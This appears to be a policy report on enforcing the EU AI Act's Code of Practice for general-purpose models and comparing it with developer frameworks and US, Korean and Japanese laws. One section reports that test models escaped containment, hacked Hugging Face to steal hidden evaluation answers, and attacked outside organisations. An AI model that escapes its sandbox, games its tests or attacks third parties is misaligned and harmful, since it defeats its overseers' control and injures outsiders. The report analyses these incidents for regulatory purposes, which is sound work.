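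The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin quoted in The Next Web, points out that the Commission can also fine a company just for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. These powers are important because the system depends heavily on what companies disclose.

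The AI Office can fine companies for breaking the Act, but not for breaking the Code alone. To fine a signatory that published its framework late, for example, it would have to show that the company had also failed in one of its legal duties, such as assessing systemic risks. The broken commitment would be useful evidence, since the company had chosen the Code as its way of meeting those duties.

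### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. According to Mätzler, the requests showed that the office expected companies to have already checked whether their models were covered, drafted their documentation and appointed an EU representative where necessary. The office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about Article 55. Mätzler had found supervision very cooperative until then.

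Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests to the news outlet Euractiv but did not name the recipients. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement, that the first requests had gone to providers of the world's most advanced models. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the safety questions concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

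The Code also covers all three, so a signatory should already have had most of the answers. If it needed weeks to find out who had evaluated its model, it had probably not been following the procedure it agreed to. The answers are confidential, however, so other governments cannot use them to judge how well the Code works.

The AI Office has also opened channels for employees, users and companies that build on other developers' models to report problems. Employees may be especially useful sources because they can tell officials whether a test took place as described in the Model Report.

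### The agents that escaped their tests

The hardest questions so far concern models that escaped their test environments. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. The Next Web reports that they were trying to steal the hidden answers to their own evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations.

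By 31 July, the Commission was in talks with both companies, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin's account of Euronews reporting. The AI Office had sent formal requests by 9 October and followed up with more questions in November.

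The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the companies had to tell the AI Office about all instances in which models breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessment and security practices. The panel contributed questions to this request. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

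Asking two developers the same questions makes their evidence slightly more comparable, but the answers still depend on what each company counts as a breach. If OpenAI reported only cases where a model reached the internet, and Anthropic also reported attempts that its safeguards had blocked, Anthropic would appear to have the bigger problem because it kept better records. The AI Office would need to give both companies the same definition before it could compare their totals.

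The Commission may soon open formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing investigations, which could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Does the Act cover tests before release?

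The Commission may have trouble applying the Act to these incidents, because the law exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption covers both incidents. On their reading, the AI Office could act if a customer's agent broke into Hugging Face, but not if the developer's own agent did the same during a test of an unreleased model.

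However, there is a reasonable argument that Article 55 covers some work before release. It requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. That mention of development would be hard to explain if all work before release were exempt. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which suggests that officials are considering a similar argument.

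Whether the exemption applies may depend largely on which models were involved. It covers work before a model's release, so a company would find it harder to invoke for a model already on sale in the EU. The models involved included Sol, which The Next Web calls OpenAI's flagship. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, but this may not help the Commission much, since OpenAI meant to keep its test inside a closed environment.

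The dispute affects the Code's value as a template. A signatory must assess the risk of loss of control before it puts a model on the market, but the model can do serious damage during the assessment. A country that copied the Code and the Act's exemption would face the same uncertainty. It could avoid this with a law that expressly covers testing and internal use.

### Staff and verification

The AI Office has few people for this work. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech AI website, reported in September that the enforcement team had 36 officials. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts had asked the Commission to expand the team to 160 by 2030. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code had wanted 100.

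A rough count of officials per model shows why critics are worried. Epoch AI counted 33 models above the training threshold in mid-2025, so there is about one official per model. If the Centre for the Governance of AI is right that there will be 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, even 160 officials would mean only 0.5 to 1.6 per model. Companies do not sell all of these models in the EU, and officials can examine similar versions together, but they also have to write guidance, deal with complaints and investigate incidents.

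AI Founders expects the AI Office to respond to complaints and choose which cases to pursue instead of checking every provider. This need not be a serious weakness when a handful of companies develop most of the riskiest models, but it becomes one if officials have time only to read a Model Report, not to repeat any of its tests.

This is the main concern of an open letter to the EU's heads of government from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three AI policy organisations. They argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, as Uuk reports. They want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about the computing power they used and their evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests, where necessary, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

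Access has so far depended partly on the companies' goodwill. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, when the AI Office could not yet enforce the Act. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release, and a few days later committed to giving outside evaluators a place inside the company. Both decisions may have been defensible, but each time the developer decided how much access outsiders would get.

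The AI Office is now considering a similar idea. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on *embedded evaluations*, in which independent evaluators get access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period, much as an employee would. Topics include whether evaluators should see incident records and models used only within the company, and when a company may delay or redact what the evaluators publish. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing the EU's own safety teams inside the leading developers.

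Embedded evaluators could check much of what the AI Office now has to take on trust. They might see, for example, that a company ran a test five times and reported only the most reassuring result. The Code does not require developers to admit embedded evaluators, but it does require "state of the art" evaluations. If several developers adopted the practice, the AI Office could therefore start to expect it from the others without changing the text. The evaluators would still need to be independent of the company hosting them.

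### The Commission's reply to its critics

The Commission maintains that the Act is strong enough to deal with the new incidents. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Virkkunen considers the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents. In September, the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

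Regnier also said that the Act was "fully enforced", but this was an overstatement, because the powers had taken effect only five weeks earlier and the AI Office had not yet opened a formal case. The Commission is right that its powers are strong, but it is still unclear whether they apply to a test before release, or whether 36 officials can use them against several large companies at once. A formal decision on the Hugging Face incident would clarify the first question more than further statements would, especially if a company challenged the decision and the EU's courts had to interpret the exemption.

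### Clarifying the Code instead of rewriting it

The Commission has not announced a revision of the Code. It has promised to review the text at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. In the meantime, the Commission is filling in the details through guidance, workshops and the Taskforce.

The European Commission's October 2026 report on how companies should allocate responsibility for risk is an example of this approach. It interprets Commitment 8 as a lawyer would a statute, from the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the rule. It then compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries and bases its recommendations on the result. This gives companies a more precise idea of what the AI Office may expect, without anyone having to renegotiate the Code.

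The same approach could work for measurement. For example, the AI Office could publish a recommended test for cyberattack capabilities and ask any company that used a different one to explain why. A common limit on acceptable risk would be harder to introduce this way, because the Code expressly lets each developer set its own.

A limit would probably require a new version of the Code, which the Commission would have to invite signatories to sign. A company that disliked a stricter rule could decline or withdraw altogether. It would still have to comply with the Act, but the AI Office would lose the detailed commitments that make the company easier to supervise. The Commission therefore has to weigh each improvement against the risk that a developer as important as OpenAI or Google will reject the Code, as Meta did.

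## Whether developers use the Code's method outside the EU

Companies that sign the Code promise to follow it for models they place on the EU market, but they can assess risks differently elsewhere. OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to do so, since each describes one process for its most advanced models, with steps that closely match the Code's. But every company decides for itself when a model needs stronger safeguards, so the same model could need them under one company's rules and not another's. Developers who haven't signed show little sign of following the Code, although researchers use it to judge them.

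### Telling the Code's influence apart from California's

Readers can easily check whether a company's safety framework names the Code, but why the company adopted a practice is harder to tell. Most of the large signatories must also publish a framework under a Californian law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. According to METR (2026), the law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. A company that rewrote its framework in December 2025 may have been responding more to SB 53 than to the Code.

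The most informative practices are those that the Code requires, California does not, and companies rarely followed before July 2025. For example, the Code requires companies to assess four specific risks, including harmful manipulation, which is not part of California's definition of catastrophic risk.

### What the companies' frameworks cover

Four signatories have published frameworks, or descriptions of them, that show how they treat the Code: OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), xAI's June 2026 framework (xAI, 2026), and Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic describes on its website. The previous version of xAI's framework (xAI, 2025) helps show what the company wrote for California.

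| Company | Does it name the Code? | Does the framework apply outside the EU? | Does it also serve California's law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes. It calls the document the public summary of its framework under the Code. | Yes, apart from a few duties limited to the EU. | Yes. |
| Google DeepMind | No. | Yes. Google sets no geographical limit. | Probably, since Google seems to have no separate document for legal requirements. |
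| Anthropic | Its description names SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements". | Apparently. Anthropic says it covers its frontier models and mentions no region. | Yes. |
| xAI | Yes, in a footnote that credits the Code for terminology. | Probably. The December 2025 version covered xAI's models in general. | The December 2025 version did. |

xAI's footnote is a modest form of uptake, because a company can borrow a term without changing any test. Its title points to California. In August 2025 xAI called the document a Risk Management Framework, and by December it was a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which is close to the term in the Californian law.

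Microsoft's framework has changed less, at least where it introduces the dangerous capabilities it tracks. Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) five months before the Code came out and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) seven months after. Both versions open the list with the same sentence and put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons first. Microsoft cannot have taken that passage from the Code, because it was already in the 2025 version.

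Meta would be the most useful comparison, since it offers models in the EU but refused to sign the Code. If it started to publish forecasts of its risk tiers, for example, the Code would be influencing a company that had not promised to follow it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, examined Meta's framework in November 2025, but that version dated from 14 July, only four days after the Code came out. That was probably too soon for Meta to have responded to the Code.

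### One document for two laws at OpenAI

OpenAI's framework combines the EU and California definitions of risk. It uses the Code's four categories of risk and California's thresholds, so a systemic risk includes a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI copied the Code's passage on weapons almost word for word, including "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use of related weapons or materials". It also cites the Code's appendix on similarly safe models to explain which reports it does not need to update.

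Some of OpenAI's promises apply only in the EU. It will update a Model Report if it has reason to doubt its earlier conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable, but only for models "subject to the EU AI Act". Its promise to write a plan to correct failures to follow the framework also applies only for the purposes of the Code. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the Code, and an American company in the group is responsible for California's law.

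These limits may not matter much for a model that OpenAI sells everywhere. If its staff repeated an assessment for the AI Office and found a higher risk, they would find it hard to justify ignoring the result in Japan. But if OpenAI kept a model out of Europe, customers elsewhere would not have the same promise of an updated report.

On 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, an account of how it has responded to EU rules. The company presents its support for the Code as a continuation of older work. It says it had tested models before release "for years", used outside experts, and followed its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, since 2023. It describes the newer Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices "align" with legal requirements, including the Code.

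This is good evidence that OpenAI finds the Code acceptable, but weak evidence that the Code changed OpenAI's practices. OpenAI does not name a test, a tier or a release decision that it changed. Its most detailed example is a programme that gives vetted defenders access to models with strong hacking skills, but it connects this programme to a Commission cybersecurity plan, not to the Code. When it launched the new framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

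### The Code's steps in Google's framework

Google's framework closely resembles the Code's method, although Google never mentions the Code in it. Google identifies risks, assesses them, adds safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and then makes a "risk acceptance determination", a term the Code also uses for this step. To identify risks, it considers a model's "capabilities, propensities, and affordances", as the Code requires. It retests a new version if the changes could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

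Any one of these similarities could be a coincidence, since risk managers in many industries follow similar steps. But Google also refers to "model-independent information", an unusual term from the Code, and "post-market monitoring", which comes from EU product safety law. An American company would have little reason to use both in a worldwide policy if it did not have the Code in mind.

The timing is also consistent with the Code having influenced Google. In September 2025, two months after the Code came out, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it would describe its risk assessment in more detail, including "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", and it set out the steps more clearly in April 2026. Because Google does not limit the process to Europe, its framework is the best public evidence that the Code's procedure has spread through a company to other markets, though it does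 not show how much Google's testers changed their work.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document for regulators. Google decided not to, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), welcomes that decision. A single document makes it harder for a company to show regulators one set of rules and use another when deciding on a release.

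Anthropic is an example of how two documents can come to differ. Until February 2026, its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to follow its recommendations for the industry.

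Under the Code, by contrast, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The Code has no general exemption for companies whose rivals are less careful. Anthropic says it will address legal requirements that go beyond its policy in separate documents, so it is not necessarily breaking the Code. But its voluntary policy, which it also offers as an example for the industry, moved away from the Code's rule seven months after Anthropic announced it would sign.

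Google also considers competitors when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If a rival's model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Google lists this as an ordinary factor, but in July 2026 the AI Office told signatories to rely on such reasoning only in exceptional circumstances. Google's framework is three months older than that guidance. If Google follows the guidance, it can either change its framework for all markets or make an exception for Europe, and its choice would be a clear test of whether the AI Office influences decisions outside the EU.

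### Where stronger safeguards begin for biological weapons

OpenAI has three tiers for biological and chemical weapons. The second is the closest match to Google's critical level, which also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, and to the first of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The Anthropic threshold comes from its voluntary policy, and its compliance framework has separate tiers.

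| | OpenAI, tier 2 | Google DeepMind, critical level | Anthropic, first threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help from the model | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree |
| What it helps them do | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Cause additional harm in the company's test scenarios | Make or obtain a weapon and use it |
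| What the company compares it with | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI | Not specified for this threshold |
| How bad the harm must be | Not specified in the tier | "Severe" | Serious potential for "catastrophic" damage |

All three companies assess whether a model would help people carry out attacks they otherwise could not, but a model could meet one company's threshold without meeting the others'. Suppose a model helps a science graduate make a small amount of a known poison but gives no useful help with spreading it, and an attack would harm a few people at most. The model seems to meet OpenAI's description of tier 2. It does not meet Anthropic's threshold, because the graduate could not use the poison to cause a catastrophe. At Google, it would reach at most a lower level, for harm that is "significant" but not "severe".

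Conversely, suppose a second model is useless to beginners but helps a small group of experienced chemists with a modest budget to cause severe harm with a known substance. It could reach Google's critical level, which depends on the group's resources and not its training. It would not reach OpenAI's second tier, which covers help to novices, or its third, which requires a new kind of threat or a model that can complete the whole process without people. Anthropic's first threshold also covers help to people with basic training, and its second covers new weapons.

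Developers also respond differently when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic applies protections that include filters on the model's answers and controls on who may bypass them. Google recommends a specific security level for the model's weights and requires a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A foreign regulator told only that a model had "reached the biological threshold" would not know what the model can do or how well the company protects it.

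The word "severe" is also ambiguous. According to GovAI's analysis, Google's critical and lower levels for these weapons differ only in whether the harm is severe or significant, and Google doesn't explain where significant harm becomes severe. Two assessors at the same company could disagree about which level applies to a model that might contribute to 30 deaths.

In practice, the companies may agree more often than their definitions suggest. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it cannot rule out that the model has done so. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the template based on the Code, notes that by August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all taken precautions with Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think respectively, because these models might have reached the companies' biological thresholds.

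METR uses this agreement to suggest a more practical tier, covering models that make it much more likely that non-experts could cause over 100 deaths with a chemical or biological weapon. A developer would presume that its model had reached the tier if the model scored about as well on biology tests as those three models, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study with novices, showed otherwise. The companies would still have to run the same tests in the same way, but they could compare the results with a known reference point. METR's tier for cyberattacks is even easier to check. A model reaches it when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

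METR's tiers are only examples. METR states that the Code does not prescribe them and that developers may choose others. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all adopted them, their methods would be more alike than the Code requires.

### Practices older than the Code

Many of the features that companies' safety policies share with the Code predate it. When METR compared these policies in August 2024, nearly a year before the Code, it found that every one used capability thresholds. Twelve companies had such policies by December 2025, when METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which added references to the Code and to SB 53.

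The influence seems to have run mostly from companies to lawmakers. When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code, it said the frameworks the Code requires build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. It also wrote that much of the compliance framework it published that December had evolved from practices it had followed for years. This account benefits companies because it makes them look responsible and new rules look less necessary, but the dates support it, at least for capability thresholds and the safeguards linked to them.

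GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* goes further and calls company frameworks a foundation for the EU AI Act itself. That claim is more convincing for the Code than for the Act, since Anthropic published the first such framework only in September 2023, a few months before EU negotiators agreed on the law. Either way, a capability threshold in a company's worldwide policy is not evidence that the Code's method has spread outside the EU.

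### What companies have adopted since

The Code's less familiar requirements are a better test, and the clearest result is for harmful manipulation. In September 2025, Google added a critical level for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. Anthropic's compliance framework did not list harmful manipulation when it came out in December 2025, but did by July 2026. OpenAI included it in May 2026. California's law does not explain these additions. Google's decision may also have had other causes, but the Code explains well why three signatories added the same risk within a year of its publication.

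The companies have been slower to work out how to measure manipulation. Google calls its level "exploratory". OpenAI gives three tiers for each of the other compulsory risks, but none for manipulation in its public summary. It argues that monitoring a model after release deals with influence campaigns better than testing it beforehand. This is reasonable for campaigns that involve thousands of accounts, which no test of a single conversation would reveal. But the Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks, so OpenAI has adopted the Code's category of manipulation without yet adopting its method.

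Few companies estimated the probability and severity of harm when the Code came out. OpenAI now says that it estimates both for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It has not published these estimates in its framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are percentages or words such as "moderate".

Companies had made little progress on the Code's other requirements by the end of 2025. That December, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave most companies' frameworks close to zero for committing to look for previously unknown risks. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Five months after the Code came out, the companies' public promises hardly reflected its duty to look for risks beyond the four compulsory ones. The low scores on tolerance are less surprising, because the Code does not require a numerical limit.

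The companies' public commitments to outside evaluation also look weaker than the Code, which normally requires it. OpenAI writes that it "may" ask external experts for input, and Google that it "may" engage outsiders where appropriate. Anthropic's policy goes further and provides for independent review of its risk reports under certain conditions. OpenAI and Google could be making firmer commitments in the confidential documents they give the AI Office, but customers and governments outside the EU cannot rely on commitments they have not seen.

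Neither OpenAI nor Google has published in its framework a forecast of when it will reach the next risk tier, although the Code requires one in the version that developers send to the AI Office. Publishing such a forecast was the feature most likely to reveal the Code's influence abroad. If companies give these forecasts only to the AI Office, other governments can't use them to prepare hospitals or power companies for a more dangerous model.

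### Chinese developers and the use of the Code by outsiders

Three of China's leading developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, have not signed the Code but appear in comparisons based on it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the Code's measures for identifying risks with the practices of these three developers and of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The institute made similar comparisons for analysing risks, reducing them and assigning responsibility.

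The institute names a safety framework and its date for each of the five American companies, but none for the three Chinese ones. The comparison therefore shows that an outsider can use the Code as a checklist for a company that has never agreed to it, but not that the company follows the Code. DeepSeek could score well on a measure because it had a similar practice for its own reasons, or badly because it had not published its practices.

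An assessor can also overstate what the Code requires. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarizes Measure 4.1 as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds" of acceptable risk for every systemic risk a company identifies. For risks beyond the compulsory four, the Code allows other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A company that didn't meet the requirement as the institute summarizes it might therefore still comply with the Code.

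These comparisons can still influence companies. If investors or customers outside Europe start to ask why a developer has no thresholds for cyberattacks, it may write some, even if it never sells a model in the EU. That would count as adoption only if the developer itself committed to the practice or showed that it had used it on a model.

METR has made this step easier for Chinese companies by offering an earlier version of its template in simplified Chinese, as well as French. That version follows the third draft of the Code, so companies using the translation would need to check it against the final text. METR later expanded the English template, and the November version (METR, 2025) also takes account of SB 53.

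A translated template shows that someone wants Chinese developers to use the Code's ideas, but it doesn't show that they do. In December 2025, METR listed twelve companies with published safety policies, and none was Chinese. Two were from elsewhere in Asia, Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, but neither has signed the Code. Both had already joined the Seoul commitments, which are a more likely reason for their policies.

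DeepSeek or Alibaba would give clearer evidence of adoption by publishing a framework that cites the Code, defines tiers for the Code's four risks, and reports how a particular model scored against them. The company would not need to sign anything or send its results to the EU, but it would have to apply the tiers to models it releases in China, where the Code has no legal force and the AI Office cannot check the results.

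## Whether laws and standards elsewhere use the same method

None of the main laws on advanced AI models in the United States, South Korea and Japan uses the Code's method as a whole. California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks, but their rules come mostly from American sources. Japan's guidelines build on the Hiroshima process, but more on its code of conduct than on its reporting framework. International and European standards bodies have so far concentrated on how organisations manage AI and on AI systems for sensitive uses such as hiring. They have focused much less on how to test a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities.

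### The laws side by side

| Instrument and status | Who is covered | Which harms count | Required assessment | Who sets the acceptable level | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The Code**: published July 2025; AI Office can enforce the underlying law since August 2026 | Signatories with models of systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Four compulsory risks, plus others the developer identifies | Full assessment of each model before release, with estimates of probability and severity | The developer, though the AI Office can object | The AI Office; the public gets a summary at most |
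| **Hiroshima framework**: voluntary; version 2.0 since May 2026 | Organisations that choose to report | Each organisation decides | None; organisations describe their practices | Each organisation | Everyone |
| **California, SB 53**: in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds | Assessment against the developer's own thresholds; report at release | The developer | The public, with redactions; a state office gets summaries on internal use |
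| **New York, RAISE Act**: amended March 2026; takes effect January 2027 | Much as in California, for models developed or operated in New York | Much as in California | Much as in California | The developer | The public, with redactions; a new state office |
| **South Korea, AI Basic Act**: in force since January 2026; fines deferred for at least a year | Operators of the most advanced systems, from 10^26 operations | Risks to life, physical safety and fundamental rights | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life | No fixed limit, so in practice the operator | The science ministry |
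| **Japan, AI Promotion Act**: fully in force since September 2025; no fines | Everyone who develops or uses AI | Broad, including crime, privacy and copyright | None that is binding; guidelines recommend it | Each organisation | No regular report |

The laws differ on which models to assess. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so the EU presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, but it falls well below the threshold in California and South Korea. California also counts later training, so a model that takes 9 × 10^25 operations to train and another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune comes under its law, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

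Most of California's duties also depend on revenue, so a well-funded laboratory that has trained a very large model but sells little would avoid them. The EU AI Act has no revenue exemption, although it applies only once the laboratory puts the model on the market.

The definitions of harm matter even more for comparing results. Alder, the invented developer whose model helps novices break into networks, counted an attack as severe if it caused at least €500 million in damage. California's threshold is about twice as high, unless more than 50 people die or are seriously injured. Its definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack that a novice directs with the model's help probably fits neither description. Alder could therefore leave its most worrying scenario out of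 its Californian assessment, but would have to analyse it for the AI Office.

California's rules on developers' internal use of their own models go further than the EU's. CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks Californian bills, notes that large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU AI Act exempts much of this use. California's law would be a better starting point than the Code for a government that wanted to regulate internal use.

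### Where California's law came from

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes four main duties that SB 53 places on developers. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report before they offer a new model to others, send risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what they do when a model crosses one.

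This looks a lot like the Code, which came out early enough to have influenced it. The Code was published on 10 July 2025, and the amendments that turned the bill into the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act date from 5 September, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

The drafting record for SB 53, however, points to a Californian source. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. The group published its final report in June 2025, and SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) likewise found that the law adopts key elements of the report. The experts could have read the Code's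 public drafts but not its final text.

The wording of California's threshold is also American. The threshold is 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and both the phrase and number appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, almost two years before the Code. The EU counts only floating-point operations.

SB 53 lacks the Code's most distinctive requirements. It does not require developers to forecast when they will reach their next risk tier, estimate the probability and severity of each harm, assess harmful manipulation, or give independent evaluators free access to their models. This suggests that Wiener's staff did not work from the Code, since they would have had to leave out nearly everything new in it.

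The texts are commonly thought to resemble each other because both draw on companies' own safety policies. This is plausible, because developers were publishing frameworks with capability thresholds from 2023 and promised more at Seoul in 2024. But it is an inference, since the expert report is the immediate source on record. SB 1047 is another possible source, because it would already have required developers to write safety protocols in 2024.

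### New York's borrowing from California

New York is the clearest case of one jurisdiction adopting another's rules. Its legislature passed its own version of the RAISE Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. In a memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amendments addressed her objections by aligning the act with California's law.

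Other accounts agree. According to a summary on JD Supra, a website for legal publications, Hochul and legislative leaders used the Californian law as their framework. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) found that Californian text had replaced much of the original. For example, New York had planned to cover models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, but it switched to California's definition.

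New York kept some rules of its own. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. MultiState notes that the final act does not require third-party audits, which earlier drafts had included. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the act as closely tracking California's law but differing in a few important ways.

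The most important difference between the two states may come from rules that New York has yet to make. The state is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the act, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) points out that the office can make rules. The office might use this power to specify how developers should present their results, which neither state's law does in detail. Until it does, a company can probably use much the same framework in both states.

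California Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Within six months a second large state had rewritten its law to match, so SB 53 has a better-documented record as a template than the EU Code of Practice does.

This record also shows that a shared text may achieve little. Developers in both states choose their own thresholds, so one company can set its limit at a model that helps experts make a weapon and another at a model that helps beginners. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks. That consensus covers which document companies should produce but doesn't extend to the tests behind it.

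### South Korea's duty to manage risk

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months before the Code came out, so the act cannot have drawn on the final text. Article 32 requires operators of very large AI systems to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

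A Korean presidential decree sets the threshold. A system must have used at least 10^26 operations in training, use the most advanced technology, and pose risks that could seriously and widely affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. The compute figure matches the American one, while the reference to fundamental rights is closer to the EU's definition of systemic risk. Officials seem to have combined ideas from several places, but neither feature is unusual enough to prove its source.

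The wording of Article 32 also resembles the Hiroshima code of conduct. The first of the code's 11 actions is to "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle". South Korea is not in the G7, but its officials could easily have known the phrase. They could just as well have taken it from general risk management, where these three steps have long been standard.

The Korean law is closer to the Code than California's in one respect, because the operator sends its results to a national authority. But the act does not specify the test conditions or the acceptable level of risk. An operator could satisfy the article's wording with a careful study of how much the model helps novices, or with a much weaker test made up of multiple-choice questions. The ministry can explain its expectations in notices and guidelines, which would be the place to look for a shared method. A Korean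 guideline recommending forecasts of risk tiers, or tests with the safeguards off, would be better evidence of the Code's influence than anything in the act.

The maximum fine in South Korea is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The Code's signatories face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover under the EU's AI Act. A large developer that sells models in both markets would have a much stronger financial reason to organise its assessments around the AI Office's questions and adapt the results for South Korea.

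### Japan and the Hiroshima process

Japan's AI Promotion Act mainly supports AI research and use. Companies must try to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful cases and give advice, but it cannot fine a developer for skipping a risk assessment. Article 13 requires the government to draw up guidelines in line with international norms.

Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two ministries first published in April 2024, draw explicitly on the Hiroshima process. They include the G7's principles for advanced AI and a request that developers of such systems follow the Hiroshima code of conduct. However, the guidelines are voluntary and came before the act. Japan also led the Hiroshima process as G7 president in 2023, so to some extent its government was adopting norms it had helped to write.

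Japanese organisations have also filed more reports under the Hiroshima framework than organisations from any other country. This shows real support, although a Japanese company can follow the code of conduct without filing a report.

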